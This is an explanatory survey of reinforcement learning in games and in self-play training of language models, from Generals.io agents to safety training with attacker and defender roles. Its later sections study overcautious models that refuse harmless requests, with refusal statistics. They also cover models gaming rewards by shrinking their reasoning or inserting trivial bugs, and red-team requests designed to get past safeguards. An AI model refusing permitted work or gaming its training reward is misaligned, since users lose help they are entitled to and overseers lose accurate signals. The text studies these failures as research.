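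Match results would hardly reveal these differences. Against the same opponent, an agent that served flat and wide and otherwise attacked on every shot would still win about 99 per cent of matches, while one that blocked serves and then played neutral shots would win about 99.9 per cent. To see how much worse the attacking style is, a tester would need to use a stronger opponent or count points instead of matches.

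Mohan could have kept the reward for continuing a rally as a learning aid without changing which shot is best. The simulator would add 0.05 each time the rally continued and subtract the accumulated total when the point ended. Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping, with a potential that grows with the length of the rally and returns to zero when the point ends.

Agents may not need any reward beyond the result of the rally. *ShuttleEnv* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a badminton simulator that also draws the result of each shot at random, using probabilities learned from matches between two elite players. Agents received a reward only for winning or losing the rally. An agent trained with PPO still won 98.3 per cent of 1,000 matches against a fixed opponent, while a policy that imitated the recorded players won 33.2 per cent.

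A richer simulator could make attacking useful for reasons that Mohan's leaves out. In *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026), badminton agents chose the direction, height and speed of each shot and where to move afterwards. They trained by self-play with PPO, with reward only for the result of the rally. Their rallies were shorter than those of professionals. One agent created an opening and finished the rally with a cross-court smash. In another rally, it defended against a smash, then hit quickly into the opposite corner.

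Position mattered a great deal in this game. When Ding made the agents return to the centre after every shot instead of letting them choose where to go, their average rating fell from 1,683 to 1,429. Mohan's simulator, by contrast, divides each player's position into only three zones, and its opponent cannot learn to expect a lob. But Ding's agents also hit more precisely than people, which helps shorten rallies, and no comparison run rewarded them for keeping a rally going. The experiment therefore does not show which difference made attacking worthwhile.

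Whether a more attacking style wins more often can also depend on the opponent. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents for the fighting game Blade & Soul. All were rewarded for winning and for gaining an advantage in health. The aggressive agent also had the largest penalties for time and for distance from its opponent. The defensive agent had neither penalty, and its reward gave more weight to its own health than to its opponent's.

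| Agent | Average fight | Wins against a standard self-play agent | Wins against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67 seconds | 59.5% | 11 of 12 |
| Balanced | 92 seconds | 63.8% | 5 of 12 |
| Defensive | 180 seconds | 63.2% | 5 of 10 |

The defensive agent's fights almost always ran to the 180-second limit. It beat the standard agent slightly more often than the aggressive agent did, but the aggressive agent did much better against people. An interview with the test players suggested that this was partly because people often need breaks between exchanges and the aggressive agent gave them none. The agents played few games against professionals, and in the preliminary test the players could choose how often to face each agent.

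Constant attack would not have the same effect on Mohan's opponent, because the simulator assumes that both players tire at similar rates and only the difference between them matters. A designer who wanted attacking tennis to win more matches would have to give the opponent weaknesses that attacks can exploit, such as having to run further for a well-placed shot.

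## Generals.io: strong play from win and loss alone

In the browser game Generals.io, an agent trained only on wins and losses attacked too much, the opposite of the StarCraft II agents' failure. A later agent, also trained only on wins and losses, beat the best human players.

Two players each start with a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Whoever captures the other's general wins. Both players move at the same time, every half second. A move takes units from one cell to a neighbouring one and leaves at least one unit behind. When armies meet, they cancel one for one and the larger army keeps the difference. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, plus a scoreboard of each side's total land and army.

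A general produces one unit every two turns. A castle produces units at the same rate, but capturing one uses up 40 to 50 units. Each plain cell a player owns gains one unit every 50 turns. Over 50 turns, a player who never leaves the general gains 25 units, while one who also holds 50 plain cells gains 75.

### The agent that attacked too much

The earlier agent, zero v3, began by imitating people. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) started with 347,000 recorded games and kept 16,320 that involved strong players. The filtering mattered because in many of the recordings neither player tried to win, and some ran to twenty thousand moves with both sides idle. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka (2026) explains that with those games left in, doing nothing was the most common action, so the imitating agent learned to do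 nothing. This passivity came from the games it imitated and did not depend on the reward for winning.

With the idle games removed, imitation learning produced a competent player. Self-play with PPO then improved it, using a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking. It won 68.8 per cent of its games against the imitation agent and climbed from about 150th to about 100th on the human ladder, but experienced players who defended well could beat it.

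Straka calls this style a local optimum because attacking worked well enough that training kept reinforcing it, and the agent explored too little to find slower plans. Small changes did not help, possibly because a castle needs 80 to 100 turns to produce as many units as were used to capture it, and until then its owner has a smaller army. An agent that takes a castle before it has learned to defend will probably lose more often against a copy of itself that attacks at every opportunity.

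To get the agent out of this style, Straka and Schmid added potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. Their potential was

Φ = 0.3 Φ(land) + 0.3 Φ(army) + 0.4 Φ(castles),

where each term is the logarithm of the agent's total divided by the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The agent now received reward as soon as it gained ground on its opponent in any of the three. It became more careful about risk and sometimes took castles, which the unshaped agent never did.

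The shaped agent won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. That is an average result of about +0.44 in a game whose value is 0, so the unshaped agent's exploitability was at least that high. Its training had failed to find a better policy that existed under the same win-and-loss reward. Different weights in the potential also led to visibly different styles of play.

The finished agent also trained against its three most recent predecessors. It beat the agent trained with shaping but without these opponents in 70.2 per cent of games, so the choice of opponents seems to have helped about as much as the shaping. After three hours of imitation learning, reinforcement learning took 36 hours on a single H100 graphics processor. The finished agent ranked among the top 25 players but won only about one in ten games against the top five.

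### Starting again without the aids

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) presented an agent trained without the human games, reward shaping and pool of past opponents used earlier. The agent played online mainly under the name Average Joe.

| | zero v3 | Average Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Imitation of strong players | Random |
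| Reward | Result plus shaping | Result only |
| Training opponents | Three latest past versions | Current copy of itself |
| Hardware | One H100 | Four H200s |
| Reinforcement learning | 36 hours | Seven days |

The main change was a simulator that ran entirely on graphics processors and was thousands of times faster than the old one. Based on the training settings, the version that played online had trained on about 40 billion turns, whereas zero v3 had learned from 143 million samples. Even if each game lasted 1,000 turns, 40 billion turns would amount to 40 million games.

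The learning method was still PPO, without discounting. Each update used only the quarter of the moves whose estimated advantage was largest in absolute value, meaning those that turned out much better or worse than expected. The entropy coefficient after t iterations was 0.05(t + 1)^(−0.2), which falls from 0.05 to about 0.006 over the run. These values are mostly below the 0.05 to 0.2 that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues in small games. Other schedules for lowering the coefficient produced agents of similar strength. According to Straka, the policy's entropy always dropped quickly to about 1, equivalent to an even choice between two or three moves, and then declined very slowly. Unusually strong random exploration is therefore unlikely to explain the agent's success.

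Generals normally start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never captures one that far away. Straka and colleagues therefore began training with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in four stages, up to 17 to 28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60 per cent of test games against a randomly moving opponent.

The same frozen version then played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder between 8 April and 8 June 2026. It saw what a human player sees and made at most one move per turn. One of its two accounts led the official standings in each of ten consecutive weeks. Counting a few games played later, it won 189 of 256 games against one of the two highest-rated humans and 32 of 50 against the other. It also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, losing the other to a connection failure.

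The size of the agent's lead over the whole field is less certain. Straka and colleagues recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 ranked games, using three settings for how fast ratings change. The agent came first each time, by 137 to 156 points. When they resampled the days of play to estimate the uncertainty, only the slowest-changing ratings gave a lead clearly above zero. The long records against the two top humans are stronger evidence. Other bots have since caught up. Straka reports that the agent slipped to second place, and Arnold (2026), who entered a Generals.io bot contest, writes that a rival entrant's bot ranked first in the world.

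### Shaping still helped

Average Joe reached superhuman play without shaping, but this does not show that shaping is useless. In the first version of their paper, Straka and colleagues reported that shaping made training unstable in the long run, but a larger experiment in the revised version reversed that result.

They trained eight agents on 18 by 18 boards, four with the result alone and four with shaping. Each had one H200, and the agents formed pairs that shared a random seed. This time the potential was

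Φ = 0.3 Φ(army) + 0.3 Φ(land),

with no term for castles. Each term reached its limit when one side had 1.6 times the other's army or 1.3 times its land. All eight agents began with nearby generals, as Average Joe had, and trained for 24 hours and then for another 24.

The shaped agents were behind on average for the first 1,500 iterations, but they led in every pair from iteration 2,500 to 6,000. Their average lead was 149 Elo points after 24 hours, at about iteration 5,000, and 93 points after 48 hours. Those leads correspond to winning about 70 and 63 per cent of games. In direct games the shaped agents did slightly better, winning 75 per cent after 24 hours and 65 per cent after 48.

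After 48 hours, the agents were nearly level in two of the four pairs, at +2 and −1 points, but the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points in the other two. Four pairs are too few to tell whether more training would have closed the remaining gap. Average Joe's run used 14 times as many processor hours as each of these runs, and nobody repeated it with shaping.

Shaping probably helped by giving earlier feedback. The training method scored each move by a weighted sum of the surprises that followed, multiplying the weight by 0.9 for each further turn, so a surprise 22 turns later counted for less than a tenth as much as an immediate one. Most moves come much more than 22 turns before the end of the game. Shaping rewards the network as soon as it takes land, so it doesn't have to learn from millions of game results that extra land makes winning more likely.

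### Why it did not settle for draws

The scoring could still reward passive play. Straka and colleagues stopped training games after 2,048 turns and scored them 0, so an agent that expected to lose could do better by surviving to the limit, as the StarCraft II agent did with its flying buildings. Draws are rare on the public ladder. In a random sample of 10,000 ranked games, 6,236 ended with a capture and the rest with a resignation.

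Without discounting, the agent had one less reason to stall. Straka adds that a discounted agent that is ahead takes needless risks to win sooner, but gives no figures for how much discounting affected play. A losing agent would still have gained from reaching the time limit.

Under the rules, a player who waits falls behind any opponent that expands. Arnold also describes the income from land as an incentive to take territory. The waiting player's general cannot move, so it will eventually face a larger army and be unable to escape. Two idle copies of an agent would stay even, but either could get ahead by taking a few empty cells. It would lose almost nothing by doing this, because the unit left on each cell still belongs to it. In Pommerman, by contrast, an untrained agent often kills itself with its first bomb.

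A failed attack in Generals.io usually loses units rather than the whole game, and it destroys as many of the defender's units as it loses. An agent can therefore improve through many small, low-risk steps between sitting still and capturing a general, whereas in the hold-or-attack model a single wrong move loses everything. The income and combat rules may have prevented passivity, but this is an inference, because none of the experiments removed the income from land or changed the score for reaching the time limit.

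Straka and colleagues give more direct evidence that early wins matter. They state that starting training with the generals at full distance was ineffective because random play so rarely captured a general. A stack of units that moves in a random direction each turn follows one particular four-step route with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. For a 17-step route, the probability is about 1 in 17 billion. The real chances are higher because there are many routes and many turns to try them, but they still shrink quickly with distance. Placing the generals close together, like Backplay in Pommerman, gave the agent wins while it still played badly.

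Even so, some runs took a long time to improve. In a separate test of training on only a quarter of the moves, two of five agents stayed on an early plateau for about 16 and 20 hours of a 24-hour run. Both would have looked permanently stuck if training had stopped at 15 hours, but one went on to overtake every agent trained on all the moves. The other finished below them all. We can't tell from their ratings whether the two agents were passive or just weak.

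Self-play also kept the opponent beatable. When two copies of an agent play until one captures the other, one wins and one loses, so the training data contain as many wins as losses however badly both play. The 2017 StarCraft II agents, by contrast, faced a fixed opponent that they never beat. Self-play cannot make games end with a capture, though, and two copies that both wait will draw. If this reasoning is right, the short starting distance produced the first captures, and self-play then kept wins and losses equal as the agent improved. Straka and colleagues did not test the effects of starting distance and self-play separately.

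## Language models in adversarial games: saying little and refusing everything

A player who waits in Generals.io soon falls behind, but in some conversation games a player can avoid losing just by saying very little. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models by self-play in several text-based contests, either to improve the models' reasoning or to make their answers safer.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In a two-player text game, the position is the conversation so far plus instructions for the player's role, and a move is a whole reply. One model usually plays both sides under different instructions. After the game, the training program compares each player's result R with a baseline b and adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

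(R − b) Σ ∇ ln π(token),

where the sum runs over every token in that player's replies. A win therefore makes all the winner's text more likely, including parts that had nothing to do with winning. Designers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, much as AlphaStar's designers penalised departures from human play, so that the model keeps its general command of language.

### Adversarial Taboo

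Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained models on a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it, tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender tries to work out the word and may announce one guess, winning if it is right and losing if it is wrong. If neither player has won after five turns, the game is a tie. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

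The defender can lose by guessing the secret word wrongly or by saying it by accident. Guessing is like attacking in the hold-or-attack model with a single follow-up move, so a defender that could otherwise tie should guess only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Short replies reduce the risk of saying the word by accident. Suppose the attacker steers the conversation so well that each word the defender says has a 0.5 per cent chance of being the secret one. The defender would then say it 63 per cent of the time over five replies of 40 words each, but about 10 per cent of the time over five replies of four words each.

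The attacker can also avoid defeat by giving no useful hints. The training vocabulary had about 50,000 words, so a defender without hints has almost no chance of guessing correctly. If the rules allow empty or irrelevant replies, these two passive policies form a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker cannot trap a defender that says nothing and the defender gains nothing by guessing without a clue. The rules and scoring therefore create a clear risk of passive play, but Cheng and colleagues describe a different problem in training.

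### Learning only from won games

Cheng and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B to imitate games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Each model then played against copies of itself. Updates from replies with negative advantages, meaning replies that led to worse results than expected, could make training unstable and damage the models' general language ability. This is probably because making one reply less likely does not necessarily make a better one more likely, so the probability may shift to nonsense.

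The researchers therefore trained each role only on the games it had won, and mixed in ordinary examples of instructions and responses. If every won game has the same weight, the expected update is

E[W ∇ ln π] = ∇P(win),

where W is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of the player's replies. Training on all games with the usual scores would instead raise P(win) − P(loss). Discarding ties and losses thus has the same effect as scoring a tie as a loss, with the same drawback that the model has no incentive to save a game.

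After three rounds of self-play, LLaMA-2 averaged 52.6 on eight benchmarks, compared with 50.2 after imitation alone. An imitation model trained further on only the ordinary examples scored 51.2. For Baichuan-2, the corresponding scores were 56.8, 55.5 and 55.8. The models' win rates against GPT-4 also rose with each round, but this measure counted a tie as half a win, so the increase could partly reflect losses turning into ties.

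Both players communicated less as training went on. This is weak evidence of passivity, because tied games had no influence on self-play training and the reward favoured quick wins. Training divided the reward for each win among the winner's replies, with each reply earning 0.8 times as much as the next. By the paper's formula, the only reply in a one-turn win earned 0.56, while the last reply in a five-turn win earned 0.27. Cheng and colleagues note that this design encourages players to interact less.

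### When replies shrink to almost nothing

Models' replies did become almost empty in *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained them by self-play on noughts and crosses, a miniature poker game and a negotiation game. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game. With plain policy-gradient training, replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 updates, leaving little more than a bare move such as "bet". *SPIRAL* calls this "thinking collapse". The average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

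Liu and colleagues blame noisy gradients. The two roles in a game may have different chances of winning, but a single baseline ignores this. Their remedy gives each role in each game its own baseline, which follows that role's recent results:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the baseline changes. With separate baselines, replies stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the reasoning score rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

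The size of this effect is a little surprising. In a game without draws, changing the baseline b from 0 to a role's average result m reduces the average value of (R − b)² from 1 to 1 − m². A role that wins 60 per cent of its games has m = 0.2, so the reduction is only 4 per cent. If it wins 90 per cent, the reduction is 64 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that separate baselines prevented the collapse, but the explanation fits best if one role won much more often than the other.

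A short reply is no safer than a long one in noughts and crosses or poker, so these models were not limiting their losses, and the reward gave them no reason to stop reasoning. Win rates in self-play could also hide the problem, because two copies that had both stopped reasoning would split their games about evenly. In normal training, the model's win rate was close to that, at 51 to 52 per cent against its version from 16 updates earlier.

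Ties can also add noise. *GameSmith* points out that when every available action leads to a tie, a nonzero baseline can still change the model, but those changes are random and average out to zero.

Several later methods also treat the two roles separately. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares its method with SPIRAL and two others that calculate advantages separately for each role. Its test games include Don't Say It, in which each player has a word to avoid and tries to make the other slip. Saying little is a safe way to avoid a word, so this game carries much the same risk as Adversarial Taboo.

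Models can also settle for small moves when larger ones might fail. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model both to insert bugs into software and to repair them. Given plain instructions, the model came to insert superficial one-line bugs that were of little use for training. The reward for inserting a bug was −1 if the bug failed validity checks, −0.8 if repair attempts always or never succeeded, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of repair attempts that succeeded.

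Suppose a one-line bug always passes the checks and the model repairs it half the time, so it earns 0.1. A harder bug that the model repairs one time in five earns 0.64 if it passes the checks, but it has to pass at least 67 per cent of the time to earn more on average. The reward may therefore have favoured small bugs while the model was still poor at making larger ones, although Wei and colleagues attribute the problem to the instructions. They got more useful bugs by telling the model to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes.

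### Why a defender might refuse everything

In safety training by self-play, one player writes requests and the other, the defender, must answer them safely. A separate judge model labels the results. If the reward penalises only harmful answers, a defender that refuses every request never loses and earns the highest possible reward. Better exploration would therefore not fix the problem. The designer has to penalise needless refusals too.

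Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and defender, using a method called Self-RedTeam that they describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. The defender receives a reward of h if its reply is harmless and −h if it is harmful. It also receives f for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and −f for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

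| Defender's reply | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | h + f | h − f |
| Harmless answer | h − f | h + f |
| Harmful answer | −h − f | −h + f |

The player writing the requests receives the negative of these rewards, so it gains from a needless refusal as well as from a harmful answer. Both players get a small extra reward for using the required format. The request writer also gets a small reward for keeping harmless requests harmless and harmful ones harmful.

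Half of the 26,000 starting requests were harmless. The refusal term depends on this mix, because a defender that received only harmful requests could earn the maximum, h + f, by refusing everything. With an even mix, refusing everything earns h on average, while a perfect defender earns h + f.

The refusal term still leaves a reason to refuse in doubtful cases. Suppose a request is harmful with probability m, and answering a harmful request always produces a harmful answer. The expected rewards are then

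answer: (h + f)(1 − 2m),

refuse: h − f(1 − 2m).

Answering is better only if m < f/(h + 2f). If h and f are equal, the defender should refuse any request with more than a one-in-three chance of being harmful. If f is a tenth of h, the limit is one in twelve. If f is zero, the defender should refuse any request that might be harmful. Some needless refusals can therefore maximize the expected reward.

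Liu and colleagues also prove that, at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified game, the defender replies safely to every request. In this game, the defender scores −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a refusal and at least 0 for any other safe answer. If one request produced a harmful answer, the other player could send it every time, and the defender would always score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything.

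This theorem does not guarantee useful answers. If no reply to some request can score more than 0, a player that always sends that request and a defender that refuses everything form a Nash equilibrium. Refusing everything is sound but passive, like playing for a draw against an opponent who blunders. Liu and colleagues exclude this policy by requiring the defender not to refuse harmless requests. But their proof uses the always-refusing defender as its fallback, so the version with this constraint needs a different fallback.

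### How often trained models refused

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two columns of results use WildJailbreak, a test set that includes harmful requests designed to get past safeguards and harmless requests that look suspicious. XSTest contains simpler harmless questions that can seem unsafe. All the trained versions used "hidden reasoning", in which the model reasons privately before replying, except where the table indicates otherwise. "Fixed requests" means that the defender trained on a fixed set of requests instead of against a learning opponent.

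| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Needless refusals, WildJailbreak | Needless refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Fixed requests | 34.5% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 2.4% | 47.2% | 1.5% |
| Self-play | 14.0% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| Self-play plus ordinary examples | 21.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% |

Without hidden reasoning, the model almost stopped giving harmful answers but refused nearly half of the suspicious-looking harmless requests. A version of Llama whose safeguards had been removed before training refused 53 per cent of these requests after the same kind of self-play. Both models had moved a long way towards refusing everything, even though the reward penalised needless refusals. The low refusal rate on XSTest shows that they did not refuse everything.

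The starting model also mattered. Qwen2.5-14B, trained by self-play without hidden reasoning, needlessly refused only 5.2 per cent of the WildJailbreak requests. Hidden reasoning may have helped Llama judge more accurately whether a request was harmful, which would leave fewer doubtful cases in which refusing earned more reward.

Liu and colleagues compared versions with different opponents, with and without hidden reasoning, and with and without the ordinary examples. They kept the refusal term in the reward throughout, so these comparisons do not measure how much it reduced needless refusals. The case for including the term is based on the reward calculation.

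The same study includes more extreme refusal by a model trained without self-play. After training with LLM-LAT, an existing safeguarding method, Llama refused 99.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions but only 17.6 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. A tester who used only one of these sets could badly misjudge how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Refusal can also spread to the role that writes the requests. In samples from self-play training, Llama declined to write them about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 0.11 per cent or less for three Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse, which carried over because both roles shared the same parameters.

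### Separate models and other rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained separate models for the two roles. In their method, AdvGame, a judge compares two replies from the defender. The judge picks the more helpful reply if the request is harmless, and the one that better redirects the user to safe, related information if it is harmful. A bare refusal should therefore lose to a useful safe reply in both cases.

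The game is also no longer zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that in a zero-sum version, the request writer could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good redirection. In AdvGame, the request writer is instead rewarded when the defender treats a harmless request as harmful or a harmful one as harmless.

They tested AdvGame and Self-RedTeam with a different judge, so the rates below are not directly comparable with those in the previous table.

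| Model | Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Needless refusals, WildJailbreak | Needless refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 69.6% | 0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 8.5% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 58.6% | 1.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 27.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | 6.4% | 30.1% | 12.0% |

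For Qwen, AdvGame greatly reduced harmful answers but slightly increased needless refusals. Llama's needless refusals fell on XSTest but rose by 29 percentage points on WildJailbreak, although Paulus and colleagues describe the overall loss of helpfulness on harmless requests as slight. Llama still refused many harmless requests that looked suspicious, even though AdvGame rewarded helpful answers to them.

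Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also mix harmless requests into training, as a precaution against the model collapsing into refusing everything. They argue that current models often use reasoning to justify a decision they have already reached. Their method rewards a model for considering unsafe interpretations in its reasoning, and separately for giving a safe final answer. When they applied one combined reward to the whole response, the model became less helpful on harmless requests. With separate rewards, their model balanced staying safe and avoiding needless refusals better than comparable open models did.

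*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains two models to cooperate instead of compete. One answers the user, and the other gives it feedback and earns a reward when the revised answer is better. Training them together reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals. The study also tested feedback that used the correct labels and a standard sentence to tell the answering model only whether its reply was unsafe or needlessly cautious. This worked less well than the trained feedback. Detailed suggestions were especially important for turning needless refusals into helpful answers.
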